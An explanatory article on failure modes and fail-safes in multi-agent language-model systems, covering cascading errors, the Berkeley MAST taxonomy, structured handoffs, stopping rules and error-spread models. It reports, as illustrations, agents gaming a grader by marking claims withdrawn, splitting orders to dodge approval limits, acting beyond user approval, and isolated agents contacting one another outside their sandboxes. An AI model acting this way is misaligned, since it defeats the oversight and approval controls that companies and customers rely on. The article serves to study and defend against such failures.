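# Fail-safes for multi-agent language-model systems: cascading failures, reward hacking and human oversight

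## Agent teams, their failures and what a fail-safe does

A language model takes in text and produces text, but cannot by itself open a file, send an email or pay a bill. A language-model agent is a model running in a loop. It plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a database query, reads the result, and plans again until it finishes or something stops it. Companies now run agents in groups as well as singly. Two or more agents whose outputs or actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, which can go wrong even when every agent in it works as its designers expected. A fail-safe is a mechanism that brings the system to a safe state when it goes wrong, such as one where it has stopped or its actions can be undone.

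### Inside one agent

The software around the model is called the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines it by four parts that must all operate during the task: the loop, an interface to tools, a way of managing what enters and leaves the model's context window (the text it can take in at one time), and control mechanisms such as limits and checks.

Suppose an agent handles insurance claims. The harness places the claim and some instructions in the context window, and the model outputs a request to look up the customer's policy. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to produce its next step. Because the model has no direct access to the database, the harness is an obvious place for safeguards. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) includes permissions among the harness's jobs, such as which commands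 need a person's confirmation and which folders the agent may write to. The same paper notes that developers train leading models using particular harnesses, so the harness affects how the agent behaves. A model that passes a safety test in one harness may therefore behave differently in another.

Authors do not agree on how to use "scaffold" and "harness". Some use "scaffold" only for the prompts and tools that developers assemble before a run, and "harness" for the software that executes the run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that one word is enough for both, because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold during the run.

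Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People can read it, or have a second model, a chain-of-thought monitor, read it along with the agent's actions and raise an alert when something looks unsafe. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian government-funded framework, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the written reasoning does not always match the strategy the model acts on, but they still rate the chain of thought among the best tools available for spotting misbehaviour.

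### Four arrangements

Suppose the insurer has four agents: an intake agent that reads the customer's documents, one that checks coverage, one that assesses the amount and one that pays.

The simplest arrangement is a chain, in which the intake agent passes its output to coverage, coverage to assessment, and assessment to payment. Often only one agent is active at a time, and if each agent also passes on the original documents, misunderstandings are unlikely.

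Alternatively, an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents, could send the policy question to one delegate and the repair bill to another, then combine the answers. Some coding tools already work this way. The delegates generally cannot see the whole task, so they are not well placed to detect when the orchestrator has divided it badly.

When agents work as peers, none of them is in charge. The four agents might discuss whether a claim is fraudulent until they agree or vote.

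Agents can also work in separate parallel runs. The insurer starts four copies of one agent, gives each its own claim and provides no way for them to message each other. It doesn't intend to build a team, but the copies share a database and a folder of templates, so one may read what another writes there.

Agents that share only a file system can still form a multi-agent system, because Reid and colleagues count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, whether or not the designer intended it. They describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, one agent there invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a second agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that came across the file then treated the list as real. Four agents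 searched for the list over four days while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. The agents also had a group chat, but the file alone was enough to spread the error.

AI companies also train and test their models in parallel runs. OpenAI does some of this work in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent's actions can reach. It gave models access to an internal store of software packages so that they could install certain software (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another made contact through an improvised message board in that store, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

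Unplanned contact between agents may be more common than planned contact, at least for now. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few connected agents on purpose, with coding tools the main exception. But assistants working for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code. A company that lists only the agent teams it designed will miss these interactions.

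### Three failures

In a cascading failure, other agents build on one agent's error until the whole system fails. For example, an insurer's intake agent might misread a repair bill of $1,400 as $14,000. The assessment agent approves the larger sum because the policy would cover it, and the payment agent sends the money and raises the customer's premium to match.

Unlike an ordinary mistake, a cascade grows. SC Media reports that OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, describes it as an initial defect amplified until it affects the whole system. Here a misread digit has led to a lost payment and a wrong premium, and each needs its own correction.

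Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way the task's designer did not intend. A grader, which is a program or model, scores the agent's work in training or testing. The insurer trains its assessment agent with a grader that rewards it for closing claims within a day. The agent learns to raise its score by marking difficult claims as withdrawn by the customer.

OpenAI recalls an old example of reward hacking in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the course. Training can reinforce this behavior, because a high score makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned it. A wider term, specification gaming, covers agents that follow the literal wording of a request but defeat its purpose, whether or not their work is scored. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, described an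 everyday case in which an assistant removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they wanted. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

The remaining failure is in human oversight, which works only if people can see what agents do, understand it and intervene in time. A claims manager must approve every payment above $5,000, and the team sends 300 requests a day. By the second week the manager spends a few seconds on each and approves the $14,000 payment along with the rest.

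### Stopping safely

Engineers call a design "fail-safe" if its own failure leaves things safe, even though it can still fail. A train's air brakes are the classic example. Pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train.

The same test works on software. Suppose the claims manager is ill and an approval request sits unanswered. The approval step is fail-safe if the payment waits, but it is only a delay if the payment goes out after an hour because no one objected. The monitor can be tested the same way, by checking whether the agents keep working when it crashes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that agents be fail-safe by default, meaning that they stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer when a situation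 is uncertain.

Stopping is less obviously safe for an agent than for a train on a clear track. If the harness halts the payment agent after it has made the bank transfer but before it has recorded it in the ledger, the next run may pay the claim again. The agencies also want agents to keep partial function when a part fails, which conflicts with stopping them outright. Someone therefore has to define the safe state for each action.

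Fail-safes in the broad sense do four jobs. Prevention keeps a fault from becoming a failure, detection reveals a failure that has begun, containment limits its spread, and recovery restores a good state afterwards. A system can succeed at one of these jobs and still fail at the next. For example, if a monitor raises an alert at midnight and nobody reads it until nine, detection has worked but the money has still been lost. The table groups common devices by their main job, with invented thresholds for the claims team.

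| Device | Main job | In the claims team |
|---|---|---|
| Checked handoff | Prevent | Intake passes on a form with fixed fields; software rejects it if a field is empty or out of range |
| Approval gate | Prevent | The harness holds payments above $5,000 until a manager agrees |
| Monitor | Detect | A second model reads the agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff to suspicious "withdrawn" claims |
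| Isolation | Contain | Each agent has its own sandbox, and only the payment agent can reach the bank |
| Spending and step limits | Contain | The harness ends any run after 50 steps or $20,000 in payments |
| Circuit breaker | Contain | Payments stop automatically after three failed transfers in a row |
| Shutdown | Contain | A manager stops the orchestrator, and the signal stops every agent it started |
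| Rollback | Recover | The insurer restores its claims database to a copy from before the fault |

Reid and colleagues place checked handoffs, which they call structured handoffs, among the most valuable technical investments a company can make. In their example, a chatbot passes on a contractor's travel request in plain prose, and the booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumption that the traveller is an executive flying business class from head office. If the chatbot had to use a form, an empty field for the departure airport would stop the booking until someone filled it in. A form does much less to catch wrong information that looks plausible, such as the $14,000 repair bill. Catching that requires comparing the form with the original document.

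Other fail-safes have similar limits. A circuit breaker trips only on events it can count as faults, so it misses a wrong payment that the bank accepts. Isolation is only as secure as the services the sandboxes share. Shutdown can miss agents that the orchestrator launched, leaving them to run unsupervised. Reid and colleagues therefore advise passing the stop signal down to those agents and giving every agent a time limit in case the signal fails. Rollback restores only the insurer's own records. It cannot recall an email, and getting money back from a customer takes at least a phone call.

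Fail-safes themselves need testing, including the human reviewers. The same authors suggest testing reviewers by slipping known errors into the approval requests and counting how many they catch.

### Why testing each agent is not enough

A company cannot show that its team of four agents is safe by testing them one at a time, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. The report describes six ways in which a team can fail through its interactions and illustrates each with an invented example.

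The first type of failure is a cascading reliability failure, in which one agent's error spreads through the others. For example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and the purchasing, production and logistics agents then order materials, book overtime and hire trucks for ten times the real demand. Those three agents would look faultless if tested alone, because each responds correctly to the number it receives. The forecaster might pass too, because language models have uneven abilities, and one that analyses markets expertly can still misread a bar chart that the test did not include.

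Two of the failure modes can occur without any single agent making an error. The first is an inter-agent communication failure. For example, a grid-management agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and a public-communications agent announces that power is back. Residents switch everything on, and the substation fails again. The second is "deficient theory of mind", where an agent fails to account for what its peers know or are about to do. For example, after a forecast predicts a surge in demand for retro games consoles, the inventory agent places a huge order while the pricing agent raises prices by 250 per cent, and the consoles sit unsold in the warehouse.

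Two other failures, monoculture collapse and conformity bias, can stop agents from catching one another's mistakes. Monoculture collapse happens when agents share a base model and so share its blind spots. For example, five fraud detectors built on one model can all miss the same new scheme, and their agreement can be mistaken for confidence. Using different models only partly helps. In the 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Conformity bias arises while the agents are talking to one another. Developers train models to be agreeable, so agents tend to go along with a confident early mistake, and each one that agrees adds to the pressure on the rest. Testing a single agent cannot reveal either problem, because both concern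 how several agents' answers relate.

The last type of failure is mixed motive dynamics, in which agents with sensible separate goals work against each other. For example, one agent must keep products in stock and another must keep cash free. When the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into lots of $9,999, which go through without approval even though the rule works as specified.

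These stories show that each failure is possible and how it would unfold, but not how often it happens, and the paper presents its list as a selection. It also grants that a group can do better than its members, since a vote can cancel out individual errors if they differ. The paper's narrow scope is a more serious limit. In July 2025 it concentrated on agents that fail through lack of ability, on the ground that these posed most of the risk to organisations at the time. It mentions reward hacking only in a footnote under mixed motives, and none of its six modes describes agents that break out of their isolation and find one another, which was a large omission a year later.

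Reid and colleagues (2026) propose testing the assembled team. All the agents run in a sandbox, in the configuration the company will use, and interact over many rounds while testers inject faults, such as a corrupted handoff or a missing agent, to see whether the team contains them. This requires many trials because the number of possible situations multiplies with each added agent, and every trial needs repeating because the same starting point can lead to different results. Existing tests mostly rely on simplified simulations, so the system a company has tested differs widely from the one it runs.

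## The Berkeley study of why agent teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted the failures in 1,642 runs of seven agent teams into 14 kinds. They named the list the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The figures below come from the third version of the paper, published in October 2025.

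The teams ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have long surpassed these, so the failure rates are out of date. The list is still in use, and several groups applied it to newer models in 2026.

### Reading the runs

Six experts read the logs of 150 runs from five of the agent teams, without a preset list of failures to look for. The logs averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and every expert spent over 20 hours on them. They noted whatever went wrong, compared each new fault with earlier ones, and merged similar faults until they found no new kinds in further logs. Social scientists call this approach grounded theory.

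Next they checked whether different people would apply the list in the same way. Three annotators labelled five runs independently, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions, then repeated the process twice, with five other runs each time. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. If two people agree on a share *p* of their labels, and would agree on a share *e* by luck alone, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck. Fifteen runs is a small test, and the annotators had spent about ten hours discussing their differences. A later round gave better evidence that the definitions are clear, with a kappa of 0.79 on two agent teams that had not been used to build the list.

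Nobody could read all 1,642 logs at that pace, so the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model label them, using the definitions and some human-labelled examples. On a sample that people had also labelled, o1 gave the same answer 94 per cent of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most failure modes are absent from most runs, and two labellers who usually answer "no" will often agree. The reported kappa of 0.77 implies that chance alone would produce about 74 per cent agreement. About one in six of the failures that o1 reported were not in the human labels, and it missed nearly a quarter of the failures that were. Its counts are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to rank failures with similar shares.

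Labels can also depend on which model assigns them. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, includes a case in which one model labelled a team's reply an empty answer and another labelled it a factual error.

The sample is also uneven, with three of the seven teams accounting for 1,357 of the 1,642 runs. These are ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate software companies, and AG2, a general toolkit that the researchers ran mostly on maths problems.

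### What went wrong

The teams' failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent. The researchers gave different teams different tasks, so these rates can't be used to rank the teams, and they depend heavily on how hard the tasks were. For example, ChatDev completed only a quarter of 32 small programming jobs, such as writing a two-player chess game, but solved about 90 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems.

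The failure-mode shares in the table add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the failures that o1 labelled. A single run can contain several failures.

| Category | Failure mode | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating finished steps | 15.7 |
| System design | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4 |
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8 |
| System design | Losing the conversation history | 2.8 |
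| System design | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5 |
| Between agents | Acting against the agent's own reasoning | 13.2 |
| Between agents | Drifting off the task | 7.4 |
| Between agents | Not asking for clarification | 6.8 |
| Between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2 |
| Between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 |
| Between agents | Withholding information | 0.85 |
| Verification | Checking wrongly | 9.1 |
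| Verification | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2 |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2 |

System design accounts for about 44 per cent of the failures, problems between agents for 32 and verification for 24. In an earlier version of the paper, based on about 200 runs, the shares were 42, 37 and 21 per cent.

One AG2 run shows a failure of system design. A maths problem about ribbon and gift bows left out the numbers needed to solve it, and the assistant agent correctly replied that it could not be solved. Its partner responded with a stock instruction to continue, and did so again when the assistant repeated its explanation. The instructions described only how to end with an answer, so they gave the agents no way to stop when a problem was unsolvable.

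In one run, HyperAgent, a team of agents that repairs software, had to fix a bug in how a program called pylint handled options it did not recognise. The agent that searches the code found the cause and worked out a repair in its reasoning, but it sent the planning agent only the file's location and an extract of code. The planning agent then set out to find a repair that the search agent already had. Cemri and colleagues trace many such cases to agents failing to work out what other agents need to know.

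MetaGPT's attempt at a chess game failed at verification. The program included rules for how pawns move but only a comment where the rules for other pieces should have been. The tests MetaGPT wrote tried permitted moves by a knight, a bishop and other pieces but did not cover the restrictions on those moves, so passing the tests could not show that the program played chess.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares MAST with failures that developers reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and finds that 63 per cent belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. MAST does make finer distinctions about coordination, but it assumes a team that shares one process. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), lost histories and repeated steps, as MAST defines them, do not arise among agents that each keep their own private context.

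### What the repairs gained

The researchers tried two kinds of repair on ChatDev and AG2: rewriting the prompts and changing how the agents worked together. They kept the underlying model the same.

In ChatDev, the prompt changes mainly specified roles, telling each agent what it is responsible for, whom it reports to and what it may decide. The agent playing the product chief had been ending discussions with the chief executive before they covered all the customer's requirements. The new prompts let only the senior agent end a conversation and told the testing agent to look for unusual cases.

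ChatDev originally passed each program through design, coding and testing in one direction. The structural change let work go back for correction until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, or until it reached a maximum number of rounds. The paper's main text attributes the resulting gain to an added check of the program against the task's overall goal, while the appendix describes a changed structure. Both passages describe the same repair, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of checking from the effect of looping.

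For AG2, the new prompt required a written verification of each answer and specified the reply to give if a problem lacked the necessary data. In the new structure, one agent reasoned through the problem, another wrote code for it, and a third compared their answers. Only the third agent could end the conversation.

| Team and task | Original (% correct) | New prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
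| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.75 | 89.75 | 85.50 |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 maths problems | 84.25 | 89.00 | 88.83 |

The paper's most prominent result, a gain of 15.6 percentage points on the small programs, amounts to five more working programs out of 32. The new prompts gained three. Even after the better repair, 19 of the 32 still failed, and Cemri and colleagues describe the ChatDev improvements as not substantial. The AG2 results are more reliable because the researchers ran each test six times. In those tests, the new structure helped with GPT-4o but made no statistically significant difference with GPT-4.

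Larger gains may be possible. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, mention improvements of up to 53 per cent from measures such as adding an agent that reminds the others of progress so far. They take the number from an earlier blog post and give no details of the test.

### Structured handoffs

Structured handoffs change how agents pass work to one another, which none of these repairs did. Reid and colleagues illustrate the steps with a travel-booking example.

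A contractor asks a company's chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney next week, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot looks up the dates and location and sends them to the booking agent in plain prose. The message is accurate but omits the departure airport and the class of travel, so the booking agent has to guess both.

To replace that message with a form, the designers turn what the booking agent needs to know into a schema, a set of named fields such as departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. The chatbot fills in what it knows, and if the booking agent finds an empty field, it sends the form back so that the chatbot can ask the contractor. A few lines of ordinary code in the harness could check for empty fields instead, which would avoid the risk of the booking agent filling a gap with a guess. Either way, the safeguard depends on the chatbot leaving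 a field empty when it doesn't know the answer.

The example is invented. Cemri and colleagues doubt that standard message formats are enough, because an agent can misjudge what its peers need whatever format it uses. Experiments from 2026 suggest that forms help most when they contain the right fields and something checks them.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, gave agent teams 48 office tasks, such as granting access to computer systems, each with two mandatory requirements, and counted how often a team committed to a decision that broke one. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, and nobody interfering, teams that passed on plain text committed to such a decision in 62.5 per cent of runs. Using a form instead reduced this only to 56.2 per cent. The rate fell to 18.8 per cent when a second model checked the decision against the form. It was 14.6 per cent when the orchestrator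 wrote each requirement as a formula, and ordinary code signed the list of formulas against tampering and checked the decision against it.

Much of that improvement came from teams ending without a decision, which happened in 39.6 per cent of runs with code checks. These teams made correct decisions 43.8 per cent of the time, the same as teams with an unchecked form. This is still a gain if a wrong decision is worse than a delay. With gpt-oss-20b, a stronger model, the unchecked form did slightly better, with 2.8 per cent bad decisions compared with 11.1 per cent for the code-checked form. Most of the problems in the checked version came from requirements that the orchestrator had copied wrongly. When the researchers supplied the correct requirements themselves, no bad decisions remained on Qwen3-8B.

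The contents of the fields matter just as much for warnings. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied handoffs in which a reviewing agent had correctly noticed that an approval was missing, but the next message played this down, for instance by calling it a formality. Agents that received such messages took the forbidden action in 85.2 per cent of runs. The rate fell to zero when the researchers added four fields to the same messages, stating that the action must stop, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do meanwhile. In a related test, the stop label was enough by itself, but when the messages named the missing approval without the label, agents still took the forbidden action in 73.4 per cent of runs.

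In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave agents a list of who was allowed to see each piece of private information. None of 48 outputs leaked private information when the list was correct, but 44 of 48 did when it was incorrect.

Structured records also help when one model takes over another's unfinished work. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, either the most recent part of the conversation or a structured record of the same length. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52.1 per cent of tasks with the record and 44.7 per cent with the recent conversation, and the other five models also improved on this measure. All six did better still with the full history, so it is best to send the record along with the full history when there is room for both.

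### Stopping rules

A stopping rule specifies who or what can end a run, on what evidence, and what happens if that evidence never arrives. Suppose the travel team finishes when the airline and the hotel have both returned a booking reference. The contractor might never answer the question about the airport, so the team needs a second ending, such as closing the request after a day and telling the contractor that it has booked nothing. It also needs a limit on steps or spending in case it reaches neither ending.

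Sebin and colleagues advise putting such rules in software outside the model. One way is a finite state machine, a program with a fixed set of stages and permitted moves between them. The travel team could move from "details missing" to "ask the contractor" or "close the request", but not to "book". The AG2 pair with the ribbon problem needed a permitted move from "cannot be solved" to "finished".

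Their advice comes from 310 runs in which an agent investigated computer outages. Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model, often stopped just before solving the problem or carried on indefinitely, and both faults were much more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. They also suggest a detector for repeated actions. However, more than 90 per cent of Kimi-K2's successful runs included repeated steps, because an agent may have to check a service several times to see whether it has recovered, so a detector that ended every run at the first repetition would stop most of the good ones. It makes more sense to look for repeated actions that produce the same result each time.

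The evidence is weaker for stopping rules than for structured handoffs. The ChatDev and AG2 repairs both changed who could end the work, but they changed other things at the same time.

### Checking the result against the request

An agent can do its own part correctly while the team produces something the user did not want. Reid and colleagues call this the task verification gap and recommend a final check of the whole output against the user's original task.

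For the travel team, the harness would save the contractor's message before any agent rewrote it. After the booking, a checker would compare that message with the airline's and hotel's records, without relying on the booking agent's account. It would look up the conference dates again, count the nights and measure the distance from the hotel to the venue. If something didn't match, the checker would send the booking back for correction or refer it to a person.

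This would catch the dates of last year's conference in a complete form, but not the wrong departure airport, because the contractor never mentioned one. The form and the final check guard against different mistakes, so a company that adopts only one will miss some of them. Ideally the check comes before payment, while the booking is still free to change.

In the Berkeley data, teams with dedicated verifiers generally had fewer failures. But many of those verifiers checked only whether a program compiled or contained unfinished comments, even when their prompts asked for thorough checks. One chess program written by ChatDev passed its reviews but failed when someone ran it.

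Weak checking persists in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports incorrect verification in 66 per cent of failed Gemini-3-Flash runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. Sebin and colleagues report the same 52-point gap for the same model, so the two works probably share data. Part of the gap may also come from how the label is defined, since an agent that accepts its own wrong answer has almost by definition checked it badly. Even so, they sensibly propose that an agent should not be able to declare an outage solved until a monitoring tool shows that the alert has cleared.

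Ordinary code can be a better checker than another model when the requirements are exact. Chen and colleagues compared the two on the same Qwen3-8B runs, after planting misleading instructions. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the code caught 78.7 per cent and the model 59.0 per cent. The model also raised more false alarms on correct decisions. But code can only check precise rules, so someone would first have to turn "a hotel near the venue" into a maximum distance. If developers also use a checker's verdicts to train the agents, the agents may learn to cheat the checker, as the section on reward hacking describes.

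### Is the design at fault, or the model?

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove these failures, because many come from how people organise the team. They compare agent teams with organisations that fail despite having capable staff. They call this a conjecture, and their data support only part of it.

In an appendix, the researchers report running ChatDev and MetaGPT on 100 programming tasks with each of two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B. With Qwen, ChatDev failed to recognise when to stop in 94 of its 100 runs, and MetaGPT in 3. Both systems used the same model and tasks, so the difference comes from the design of the team.

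Totals from the same appendix show that changing the model reduced failures more than changing the framework did. Across all 14 failure modes, replacing CodeLlama with Qwen cut the number of failures from 801 to 293 in ChatDev and from 580 to 213 in MetaGPT, or about 63 per cent in each. Replacing ChatDev with MetaGPT cut it by less than 30 per cent with either model. CodeLlama was weak even for its time, so this comparison is likely to show a large benefit from a better model. Still, the totals show that design was not the main cause of failure in every team.

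The choice of failures also biases the result, because the researchers deliberately concentrated on those that better design might reduce. For example, they classify disobeying the task's requirements as a system design failure, while acknowledging that the model's own limits may be the cause.

Many of these failures do not require a team. Sebin and colleagues used MAST to label 310 outage investigations by a single agent with tools, and found most of the same failures. They kept the agent's design the same and changed the model. Mean recall, the average share of the correct causes that the agent named, was 75.5 per cent with Gemini-3-Flash and 12.4 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B. Failed runs contained an average of 2.6 failure modes with Gemini and 5.3 with GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS lost the conversation history in 24 per cent of runs, while Gemini never did. Better models seem to remove some of the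 failures on the Berkeley list, but not yet poor verification.

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises two further experiments from 2026. In Silo-Bench, researchers divided the information needed for a problem among several agents. The agents passed it on but failed to combine it into the right answer, a failure that better messaging would not fix. In MAS-FIRE, researchers planted faults in working teams, including an instruction that made one agent accept whatever another told it. Teams running DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6 per cent for robustness against this fault, while teams running GPT-5, generally the stronger model, scored 6.3 per cent. Meiklejohn attributes the difference to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones. A company that upgrades the model in a working team therefore needs to test the whole team again.

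## Experiments on how one error spreads through a team

The Berkeley researchers sorted failures after they happened. Other groups have started with an error and followed it from agent to agent, and their results differ on whether a team makes the error worse. Two calculations with invented numbers help in interpreting these experiments.

### Compounding and spreading

Suppose a job takes ten steps, each step is right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, so one error doesn't change the chance of another. The chance that all ten steps are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. A check after each step that catches four in five errors and has them corrected cuts the error rate per step from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, which raises the chance of a faultless run to about 90 per cent.

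Here each error is a fresh accident. In a cascade one error produces others, so it also matters how many agents read a faulty message. Let *k* be the number of readers, *q* the chance that a reader adopts the error, and *c* the share of errors that checks catch first. The average number of other agents that each wrong agent misleads is then

*R* = *k* · *q* · (1 − *c*)

If three agents read each output and each has an even chance of adopting an error in it, *R* is 1.5 without checks. The first wrong agent misleads 1.5 others on average, those mislead another 2.25, and the error keeps spreading until no agents are left to mislead. If checks catch 40 per cent of errors, *R* is 0.9 and the error dies out. Epidemiologists use the same threshold, an *R* of 1, to judge whether an infection will spread.

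An error can still spread widely when *R* is below the threshold. With *R* at 0.9, the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10, so in a large team an error that is dying out still misleads about nine agents after the first. In a team of four, it could easily reach everyone. Better checks therefore still help below the threshold. If they catch 60 per cent of errors, *R* is 0.6 and the total falls to 2.5.

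### When agents make the same mistake

Both calculations assume independent errors, and so does some of the published theory. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), for example, assumes independence in its theorem on how different team structures multiply errors. But language models' errors are often not independent. In the study of more than 350 models mentioned earlier, wrong answers matched about 60 per cent of the time. Independent errors would match only a third of the time if each question had three equally likely wrong answers.

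A checker catches fewer errors when it tends to make the same ones as the workers. If the checker in the ten-step job runs on the same model as the workers, and so misses half of their errors instead of a fifth, the chance of a faultless run falls from 90 per cent to about 78.

Correlated errors can also make failures rarer. Suppose each of ten steps is right 95 per cent of the time and no one checks the work. If the errors are independent, about 60 per cent of runs succeed. In the extreme case where a single misreading causes every error, the ten steps are either all right or all wrong, so 95 per cent of runs succeed. But a checker that shares the misreading catches none of the failures.

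Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much a team's accuracy falls when its agents share an error. They built six kinds of agent team on each of three Qwen models and gave the teams questions that required facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when a factual error reached only one agent, and by 16 to 27 points when it reached every agent that read the shared input. The largest model was the most accurate in every kind of team when the input was clean, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points to a shared error.

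The agents in this experiment shared wrong information, which is not quite the same as sharing a blind spot from training. The results still give reason to worry about blind spots, because in both cases no agent knows the right answer and can object to the wrong one.

### One false statement in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a team as a graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second reads the first's output. They follow a single false claim through the graph and estimate *sᵢ*(*t*), the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*. An agent holds the claim if it states the claim or relies on it in its work, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

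From one round to the next, the probability changes as follows:

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) · *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) · *fᵢ*(*t*)

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim, each of which gives it up with probability *δ*. The second covers agents that do not hold it yet, and *fᵢ* is the probability that at least one of the agents they read passes it on. Xie and colleagues assume that each agent holding the claim passes it to each of its readers independently, with probability *β*. If *β* were 0.4, an agent would adopt the claim 40 per cent of the time after reading it from one other agent, 64 per cent after two and 78 per cent after three, even if those agents had copied it from one another.

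While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if *β* · *ρ*(*A*) is greater than *δ*. The risk criterion is the ratio of the two:

*R* = *β* · *ρ*(*A*) / *δ*

Here *A* is the table of who reads whom, and its spectral radius, *ρ*(*A*), is roughly the number of readers per agent along routes where messages can circulate. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another, and 2 for an orchestrator that exchanges messages with four workers. Dividing by *δ* accounts for how long an agent repeats a claim, which averages 1/*δ* rounds if the agent gives up the claim with probability *δ* per round. The criterion therefore resembles *k* · *q* · (1 − *c*), with the agents' own forgetting and self-correction in place of a check.

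The criterion doesn't predict how far an error spreads through a one-way chain of agents. No message in such a chain returns to an earlier agent, so *ρ*(*A*) is zero and the criterion predicts no growth. Yet when Xie and colleagues tracked a marked piece of text through a chain of five agents, it reached 92 per cent of them. An error can spread through a chain without multiplying, because each agent only has to pass it to the next. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

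The fitted values of *δ* were between zero and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the text once they had it. This is weak evidence about beliefs, because the text was a meaningless code word that no agent had reason to doubt.

A second experiment used a plausible but false statement. The researchers built teams of three or four agents, with reviewers as well as workers, in six common frameworks, including MetaGPT and AutoGen. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the statement by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89 per cent of agents had adopted it.

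In teams with an orchestrator, errors spread much further when they began with the orchestrator than when they began with a worker. In LangGraph, an error that started with the orchestrator reached the whole team, while one that started with a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of it. The figures for CrewAI were 100 and 15.9 per cent. An orchestrator can stop a worker's mistake by not repeating it, but no other agent can intercept the orchestrator's own mistakes before they reach the workers. A company that can thoroughly check only one agent's output should probably check the orchestrator's.

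The researchers also argue that errors become harder to remove over time, as agents build plans and code on them. They cite the amount of work already contaminated when a correction arrived, which averaged one round at the second step and 3.9 rounds at the sixth. This measures how much work needed cleaning up, which would grow with delay in almost any team, but not whether the agents resisted the correction.

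### Tracing claims to their source

To stop errors from spreading, Xie and colleagues put a layer of software between the agents. It reads each message before delivery and leaves the team's structure as it is.

Suppose the insurer's assessment agent writes that the repair bill is $14,000 and that the policy covers it. The layer splits this message into two claims, one about the amount and one about coverage, and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from the record, blocks those that contradict it, and marks the rest as uncertain. For example, it would block the $14,000 claim if the record listed the bill as $1,400.

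The layer has three modes for uncertain claims. The fast mode delivers them with a warning tag. The balanced mode verifies those that come from influential agents, such as the one that makes the final decision, and the strict mode verifies them all. To verify a claim, the layer looks it up in a knowledge base and asks a language model to judge the evidence.

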